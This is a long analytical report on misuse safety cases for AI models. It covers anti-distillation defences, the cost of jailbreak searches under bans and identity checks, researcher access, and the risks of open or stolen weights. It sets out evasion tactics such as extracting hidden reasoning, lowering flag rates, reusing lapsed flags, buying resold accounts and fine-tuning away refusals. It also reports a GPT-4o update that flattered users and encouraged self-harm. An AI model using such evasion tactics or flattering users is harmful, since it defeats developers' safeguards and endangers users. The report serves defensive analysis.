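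The check also breaks some legitimate software that alters what came before a thinking block. Programs that run long tasks often replace older messages with a summary to keep the conversation from growing too long, which is called compaction. Others insert reminders into the system prompt or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers beta substitutes for compaction and for changing tools, and expects compaction to be the most common reason customers need to rewrite their software. Dropping the thinking blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates, which the customer pays for. Anthropic's own coding and chat products handle the change automatically.

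### The effect on distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that the company's methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer than before.

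A model trained to copy another can learn more from the original's hidden reasoning than from its final answers. Anthropic tested the value of this reasoning by training models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and measuring their performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The second copy had about 44 per cent more failures but still solved most of the problems, so hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less effective without preventing it. How much of the benefit the summaries preserved depends on the model's score before this training.

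The fall of 90 to 99 per cent is the combined effect of several defences, so it doesn't measure preserved thinking alone. Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. It has reportedly blocked requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits.

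A classifier can also catch methods that preserved thinking can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes prompts in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out. This method doesn't require a hidden block or edits to earlier messages. The result may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but it can still serve as training data.

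Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but an AI agent can make hundreds of requests during a single task. If each request had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 200 requests would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers studying how models reason.

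Customers may also have to pay for legitimate requests that safeguards block by mistake, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for requests that Claude refused before producing any output, but on 24 September it began charging again for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

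The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and has an independent chance *s* of getting through. If blocked attempts are free, the attacker pays *c* for each success. If every attempt costs money, the expected price is

*c* / *s*.

If one attempt in 500 succeeds, the attacker pays for 500 attempts per success on average. A charge per attempt adds little to the attacker's cost when most attempts succeed, so it is useful mainly alongside a strong classifier.

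OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes defences that include training, safeguards and the detection of coordinated campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises its main result: attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 500 per success instead of two. OpenAI's API now drops the later reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, much as Anthropic's can.

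The comparison is between two different models, so the restrictions may explain only part of the improvement. It also comes from an internal test, and a defence can do well against the attacks its developers expect but fail against someone who adapts to it, as Nasr and colleagues repeatedly found with published defences. Anthropic's figure is better in that it describes what distillers obtained from a working service, but it can include only the extraction Anthropic detects.

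### The effect on jailbreaks

Someone distilling a model needs a great many replies, while someone jailbreaking it may need only a few. In its February post, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. Cutting a campaign of that size by 99 per cent would still leave about 160,000 exchanges. The cut could ruin a plan to train a competing model, but the remaining exchanges would be more than enough for someone who wanted instructions for a weapon. A safety case therefore can't assume that successful jailbreaks fall as much as harvested reasoning does.

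The restrictions may still make some jailbreaks harder. Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed far fewer queries when they could see the model's full reasoning, though the reduction may differ on current products with separate classifiers. Customers can still ask for a readable summary of the reasoning on Claude models such as Fable 5, and this might show an attacker whether the model is close to complying. The developer could test this by giving one red team the summaries and another only the answers, then comparing how many queries each needs.

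Panfilov and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning sometimes contains harmful information that its final answer leaves out. Protecting the reasoning has a more direct benefit in these cases, because an attacker who recovers it has already got past the model's refusal. A developer could reasonably cite preserved thinking as a safeguard against this kind of leak, and support the claim with tests on harmful requests.

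Charging for blocked requests probably does little by itself to stop an automated jailbreak search. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took hundreds of thousands of queries, but they cost only a few hundred dollars, a small part of the novice's budget in the example safety case. Tighter usage limits could hinder the search more, because they slow it as well as raising its cost.

### What researchers lose

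The API features that help attackers also help people looking for faults. Logprobs let a researcher see a model becoming more willing to answer before it does. Fixed sampling settings make experiments harder to repeat, and researchers may be unable to check an earlier result if the model has been retired.

Casper and colleagues argue that testing a model only through queries misses important problems. With access to the weights and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study why a model fails and retrain it to uncover hidden abilities. API features gave outsiders a small part of that access. As companies withdraw these features, independent auditors come closer to having only queries, which Casper and colleagues consider inadequate.

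*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that a model's owner has a commercial incentive to hide token probabilities, summarise reasoning and otherwise limit what users can do, because competitors can learn from the model's outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives Gemini as an example. Google first showed users the model's reasoning, and prominent early research relied on it, but the company soon hid it. The commentary suggests that Google probably did this for fear of distillation, though this is the commentator's guess and not Google's explanation.

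Hiding a model's reasoning also affects ordinary customers. O'Shei argues that people running AI agents need the reasoning to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions and to intervene before it does damage. O'Shei accepts that reasoning is not a fully reliable account of what a model is doing, but it may provide the first warning. In April 2026 testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the broader problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

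One answer is to give trusted outsiders access that ordinary customers don't have. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, proposed a way to do this in May 2026 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Their proposal draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts.

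The core of the proposal is a matrix of access and risk. It has six types of access, ranging from ordinary queries to the model's internals, its training data and the computers that run it. For each type, the matrix rates the severity of seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities, as in distillation;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways round its safeguards;
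- accidental exposure;
- compromised login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The developer and evaluator can use the ratings to choose precautions. Someone who needs only logprobs could work under lighter controls than someone who needs the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend granting the least access the task requires, for a limited time, with technical, procedural and contractual protections. They also assign each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both, which matters because anyone who steals an evaluator's password gets the evaluator's access.

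The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft or misuse, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, and participants included people from AI companies and independent evaluators. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators, who may have legal powers to demand access.

Some vetted access already exists. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers its classifier scores, and it lets researchers apply to keep using several retired Claude models. But the developer usually decides who gets in and what they can see, so vetted access is a poor replacement for public access when the company doesn't know the researcher or would rather not have something tested. Labunets and colleagues, for example, found their attack on Gemini through a service that any customer could use.

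Vetted access also widens the gap between what testers and attackers can use. If customers lose logprobs while the red team keeps them, more of the team's results will resemble the forty-hour search with access to the classifier's score. The effort that search took is a poor guide to how much a customer would need.

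## How much do identity checks, bans and monitoring add to the price of a query?

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer running the same attack would have had to keep paying for new accounts to replace banned ones. On plausible assumptions, the new accounts would have cost about a hundred times as much as the queries. That estimate changes greatly with the developer's ban rule and the price of an account, which depends partly on what the developer requires to open one.

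### Grades of query access

OpenAI may require customers to prove their identity before they use certain models or features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual must show a physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. When OpenAI introduced the rule in April 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). People who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the check adds nothing to the price of attacking models that don't require it. Anthropic checks identities in only a few situations, and its *Identity verification on Claude* says the check should take less than five minutes.

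Both companies also vet people who want help with sensitive security work, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. An individual can apply for Daybreak Blue with a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device for logging in. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations, and only under Red do the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, refuse fewer security requests. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI released it to a small number of customers on 5 November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

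Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for firms that specialise in testing computer systems by attacking them and organisations' in-house red teams. Both must supply evidence such as professional certifications or a past test report, and can enrol up to 75 users. The highest tier covers work on systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

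The most restricted grade of access is open only to partners the developer chooses. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, through a programme for securing important software. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest Mythos model through verification programmes.

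| Grade of query access | What the customer must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Little or nothing that proves who they are | Claude's free plan |
| Paid | A means of payment | Claude Pro, or an API account |
| Identity-checked | A government ID and perhaps a selfie | OpenAI's verified organisations |
| Vetted | Evidence of legitimate work and a secure login | Daybreak, Cyber Verification Program |
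| Named partner | An agreement with the developer | Project Glasswing |

A vetted account is harder to get but more useful to an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. An attacker who gets into a Mythos account may therefore not need a jailbreak for requests that Fable would block. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

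### Getting in without permission

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They were a small group in a private Discord channel who guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They got in through an outside contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked as a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

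The group needed only one person with some legitimate access, rather than thousands of accounts. The risk that someone leaks their access grows with the number of people who have a login. Suppose 200 partner organisations each give access to 50 people, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

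Checks can also fail because of the developer's own mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and revoked the affected Daybreak Blue accounts' access, and their owners had to apply again.

A developer that hosts the model can still limit the damage. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, and it can close an account. A safety case that relies on vetting should include an estimate of how long an intruder could use the model before their account was closed, and how much harm they could do in that time with weaker safeguards.

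### The bill for 33,000 accounts

For an attack through ordinary accounts, the cost of bans depends on four numbers. Let *N* be the number of queries, *f* the share that the safeguards flag, *k* the number of flags that gets an account banned and *a* the price of a new account. Then

accounts lost = *N* · *f* / *k*

cost of accounts = *a* · *N* · *f* / *k*.

Suppose an attack needs 660,000 queries, half of them are flagged, the developer bans an account after ten flags, and an account costs $1. The attack produces 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, which cost $33,000. That is about a hundred times the $330 query bill and just above the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues set as the ceiling for a novice. Each query costs 0.05 cents to send and another 5 cents in lost accounts.

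Only the number of queries comes from a real attack. The other three inputs are assumptions, and changing any of them changes the total in proportion.

| Assumption changed | Accounts lost | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $33,000 |
| 5% of queries flagged | 3,300 | $3,300 |
| Ban after one flag | 330,000 | $330,000 |
| Ban after 100 flags | 3,300 | $3,300 |
| Accounts cost 10 cents | 33,000 | $3,300 |
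| Accounts cost $20 | 33,000 | $660,000 |

The starting case is so close to the novice's $30,000 budget that the attack would fit within it if accounts cost 89 cents each. But a novice who spent $29,000 on accounts would have almost nothing left for the rest of the project, so bans could defeat the plan well before spending on accounts reached that limit. The number of queries matters as much as the price of an account. The red teamers who beat an older version of Anthropic's classifiers used about 174,000 queries per jailbreak, which would cost $8,700 in accounts on the same assumptions.

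An attacker can lower the flag rate by sending safer prompts, but learns less from each answer. An answer gives about 0.29 bits when the safeguards flag 5 per cent of queries, compared with one bit when they flag half. If the search needs the same total information, it takes about 2.3 million queries at the 5 per cent rate, which produce 115,000 flags and use up 11,500 accounts. The account bill falls by about two-thirds, to $11,500, rather than by the nine-tenths the table gives for the same flag rate. This is a rough guide, since a jailbreak search can't use every bit equally well.

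Strict ban rules also catch innocent customers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a company that sends 10,000 legitimate requests can expect ten flags. If one flag triggered a ban, a customer would have a 63 per cent chance of losing the account within 1,000 legitimate requests. Letting flags expire reduces these mistakes but also helps attackers. If flags lapse after a month, an attacker with 3,300 accounts can stop using each one after nine flags, wait for them to lapse, and finish the search in about 11 months for $3,300, though the developer may have changed the classifier by then.

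Developers can make bans much more expensive for attackers by finding linked accounts. If each ban also removes nine accounts that the attacker has not yet used, the bill rises tenfold, to $330,000. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it bans whole networks at once, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

A price of one dollar per account is plausible only if people can open accounts in bulk. With a strict identity check, the attacker would need 33,000 people's documents and probably their faces. Someone working alone at five minutes per account would also need 2,750 hours to open that many, well over a year of full-time work. The team that estimates the delay from bans in Clymer and colleagues' safety case should also try to buy accounts, because buying them could save an attacker most of those hours.

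An attacker will look for the cheapest account that leads to the same safeguards. If one classifier guards both a free product and an identity-checked API, an attacker can search for a jailbreak on the free product and use the finished prompt on the API. The identity check then makes the jailbreak more expensive to use but not to find. Developers also sell the same models through cloud platforms, so the price of a query should be calculated for the easiest route available to customers.

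### How easily people obtain accounts

The best evidence comes from distillation campaigns that developers and the US government disclosed in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account on average, compared with 20 in the calculation above. At 670 queries per account, the 660,000-query search would take fewer than 1,000 accounts.

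A distiller's prompts can look like ordinary requests for data analysis, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly because similar prompts were repeated across many accounts. Someone searching for the boundary of a bioweapons classifier is easier to detect because they trigger it repeatedly. The average of 670 is therefore a better guide to how long an account lasts when its individual prompts look harmless.

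The campaigns provide more evidence about the supply of accounts. The companies bought access from commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude and other models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and Just Security reports that this happened within hours. An attacker who could buy from such a network would not need to open accounts, and the reseller would bear the cost of each ban at first. The reseller might then raise its prices or drop the customer, if it could tell which customer had caused the bans.

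Proxies can also hide an attack among other people's requests. The 20,000-account network mixed distillation queries with unrelated traffic. If a developer bans accounts for their share of flagged queries, an attacker can keep that share low by using accounts that also carry thousands of innocent requests. A rule that counts total flags is harder to evade this way but more likely to ban busy legitimate customers.

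In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote about the same market in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They describe resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

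The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. These signs don't depend on what a prompt contains, so they could also expose a jailbreak search. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A similar tactic might disrupt a jailbreak search that relies on accurate information about which prompts are blocked. If the service sometimes gave suspicious accounts the wrong verdict, the attacker would have to repeat queries to find the right one.

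OpenAI's account of the July campaign that copied its models' hidden reasoning gives some idea of how quickly a developer can react. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the count had reached 15,000 users. Four prompts per user is too few to reach a limit of ten flags, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts. The operators had nearly four weeks from the first known activity, but only a few days at high volume. OpenAI then tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

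A provider might well notice a search of 660,000 queries. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's distillation campaign of just over 150,000 exchanges to specific researchers, and Google detected a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. But detection makes a search more expensive only if it happens before the search finishes.

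The accused distillers were companies with money, staff and a commercial reason to build up thousands of accounts, so their success doesn't show that a lone novice could do the same. But it makes assuming that accounts are scarce risky, particularly since resellers also serve ordinary customers in places where the developer doesn't sell its models. A safety case about novices needs evidence of what a small buyer would pay, how many accounts they could get before being cheated or caught, and how long those accounts would last if repeatedly flagged.

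### Attacks that escape the bill

Bans add little to the cost of an attack prepared on an open model. If 2 per cent of candidates transfer, an attacker needs 149 independent candidates for a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. Even if the safeguards flag every failure, the attacker loses at most 15 accounts, or $15 at a dollar each. At $20 each, the loss would still be only $300.

Only the person who does the search has to pay these costs, too. If someone spends $33,000 on accounts to find a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next person pays almost nothing, and because the prompt gets past the classifier, using it may not produce any flags. The finder could also recover the money by selling it to 100 people for $330 each, which a novice could easily afford. The developer can limit this trade by finding the jailbreak and retraining its classifiers before many people have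 used it.

A developer should calculate the cost of bans separately for each attack, based on how many flagged queries the attack sends to the real product. For a copied jailbreak, that number may be zero, in which case the evasion cost is what the attacker pays for the copy.

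## What changes when an attacker has the weights?

Someone who runs a model on their own computers has no account to lose and no classifier to get past. They can evade the remaining safeguards by retraining the model once, and after that each harmful request takes only computer time. Most of a misuse safety case stops applying, because it describes a service that the attacker no longer uses.

Attackers can get weights in three ways. A developer may publish them, which makes the model "open-weight", or a thief may copy them. Someone may also train another model on the original's replies, which produces new weights with some of the same abilities.

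### What is left of the safeguards

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor all the copies or withdraw them. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the old version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

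An attacker who copies a model's weights also gets its refusal training, but can remove it with further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. People have published thousands of open models with their safeguards removed in this way.

Some developers also try "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. A likely reason is that late training mostly hides an ability, so a little more training can bring it back.

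| Safeguard | Does it still work on a copy? |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | No: the holder runs the model without them |
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | No: there is no account to check or close |
| Patches and withdrawal | No: existing copies stay as they are |
| Refusal training | Only until someone retrains the model |
| Unlearning | Usually the same, with somewhat more retraining |
| Leaving knowledge out of training | Partly: the attacker has to supply the knowledge |

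### Why the developer has to predict later attacks

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month (C2.1), so its evaluations only have to bound the risk one month ahead (C2.2). Once the weights are released, C2.1 is false, and the bound has to cover as long as anyone might use the model, which could be years. C3, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, is false from the first day. C1 also needs redoing, because criminal groups and states can download the model as easily as novices can.

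In the several years after a model's release, attackers will gain methods that nobody could have tested beforehand. Gradient attacks on text went from unreliable to fairly effective within months, as the *Claudini* results showed. Better software for running agents may let an old model finish tasks it used to fail, and somebody may publish the training data an attacker lacked. A developer therefore needs a margin between what the model can do under the best current attack and what would be dangerous. There is no established way to choose that margin.

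As better models appear, an old release becomes less attractive to attackers and adds less harm, but only because they can get something more capable.

Developers can't change the copies others hold once they release a model's weights, so some offer the model as a service first. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay, a developer can learn how customers misuse the hosted model, but it learns less about what they would do after retraining it.

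### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a far stronger attacker than the novice with $30,000. Their attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

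They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero, and its scores on general science questions held up. They then trained it further in two subjects:

- In biology, the model practised with a web browser on expert datasets and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. It finished one point ahead of OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and behind it on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.
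- In cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 hacking puzzles. This barely helped, partly because the original model had never refused such tasks. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either subject. This is much better evidence for an inability argument than a refusal rate, because it measures the model an attacker would have after retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release.

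Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker could improve on each of these.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

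### Knowledge the model never had

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed much more. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which removed about 8 per cent of documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

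The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. It soon stopped working even when the retraining used only Wikipedia articles.

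O'Brien and colleagues say this is not much retraining in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The relatively harmless dataset family they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. That could be decisive for a novice with $30,000, but once one person has paid and shared the result, others can use it without paying again, as with a shared jailbreak.

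Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could answer questions about a paper when the researchers put its abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the dangerous document could read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long project, in which the user also needs help interpreting the documents and diagnosing failures. It is still unclear how well a model that didn't learn the subject in training can provide that help, compared with one that did.

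Later researchers have tried to make ignorance last longer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which wastes less good text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train against the unwanted subject. Ordinary training changes the weights, θ, to reduce the error *L* in predicting text. Every 50 steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on text from the unwanted subject. In simplified form, the two steps are

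θ ← θ − η∇*L*(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(unwanted text),

where ∇*L* is the gradient, η sets the size of a normal step and *c* makes the reverse step larger.

Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how much retraining on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents and training against the subject |
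|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage over document filtering grew from three times to 20 times as the models got larger, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is about a hundredth of one per cent of what the largest model saw in training, and an attacker could train on that many very quickly. The absolute figures are also far below those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of further training. The two teams measured different things, and predicting the text of medical papers is probably easier to relearn than answering questions about dangerous biology. A safety case that quotes a number of tokens has to state what the attacker regained by training on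 them.

### How much hacking skill Moonshot removed

Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the best evidence so far on this from a leading model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in general coding data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept ordinary coding tasks.

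Moonshot then tested models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks solved |
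|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained K3, so it probably retained K3's existing security knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models were never trained on the filtered text.

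The 81 per cent figure is also for the model before an attacker retrains it. An attacker who added security tasks back might approach 90.5 per cent, but would need suitable data and a lot of computing power. Even running K3 takes the memory of 18 H100 processors, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Many novices could not run a private copy, but a company with the hardware can host the model for others without adding classifiers.

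### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights private has to consider theft. The usual terms for discussing it come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The report sorts attackers into five levels of capacity and matches each level with a security level (SL) that should stop them.

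| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Developers' actual security levels are not public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups, but did not aim to stop highly capable states or insiders with sophisticated access. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers to defend against. SL5 is still a goal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down the requirements.

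The best-known leaks happened without a break-in, after the weights had already left the developer's own systems. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. These leaks are good evidence that each extra holder of the weights adds risk, but we can't infer much from them about how well a locked-down data centre would resist a state.

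In Clymer and colleagues' example, C3 covers theft only through a judgement about outsiders. A developer could put a number on the risk instead. If *q*ᵢ is the yearly chance that the weights escape by route *i*, and *H*ᵢ is the harm to expect afterwards, then

total risk = risk from the hosted service + Σᵢ *q*ᵢ · *H*ᵢ.

The routes need separate terms because the person who steals the weights may not be the person who eventually uses them. A novice could never steal weights from a data centre, but every novice can get them if a thief posts them online. If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, it gains a great deal itself, but novices still have no access to them.

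Suppose the threshold is ten expected deaths a year, the hosted service accounts for four, and a public leak would cause 1,000 expected deaths before the model became obsolete. The deployment passes if the yearly chance of a leak is 0.1 per cent, which brings the total to five, but fails if the chance is 1 per cent, which brings it to 14. The total reaches the threshold when the chance is 0.6 per cent.

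No one can measure the chance that precisely. If developers had gone 20 company-years without a theft, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 company-years without a theft, and both the thieves and the defences would change greatly in that time. A careful thief might also leave no trace, so an absence of known thefts is weaker evidence than it looks. The security levels don't provide an estimate either, because they describe which attackers a defence should stop but not how many will try.

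A developer can still test whether its conclusion holds across a range of plausible figures. In the example, a safety case that holds only below 0.6 per cent depends on a guess, while one that would still hold at 10 per cent depends little on the exact figure.

Securing a model's weights does not protect the techniques used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to training techniques and lists 44 ways to steal them. A spy can pass on some techniques in a short conversation. The thief would still have to train a model, but could choose which safeguards to include, if any.

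### Copies made from replies

Even if a model's weights are secure, an attacker with only query access can distill the model and obtain the weights of a weaker copy. The copy doesn't include the original's classifiers, and the attacker can leave refusals out of the training data or remove them from the copy later.

This is a problem for a misuse safety case because every reply may be harmless. A copy can learn general coding or science skills from replies to ordinary questions, which no misuse classifier would block. The campaigns described earlier were large enough for developers to detect, but banning the attackers does not recover the replies they have already collected.

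A model trained on another model's outputs may be weakest where the original had the strongest safeguards. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor results on software exploits fit the accusation. If Fable refused to write exploits, K3 would have had few to learn from. This is weak evidence of copying, because a less capable model would also do badly on such tests.

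The weakness did not last. About three months separated K3's planned weight release from that of K3.1 Pro, which solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks. Moonshot attributes the gain to its own further training. A developer that relies on gaps in a distilled copy's abilities should consider how soon the copy's owner could fill them.

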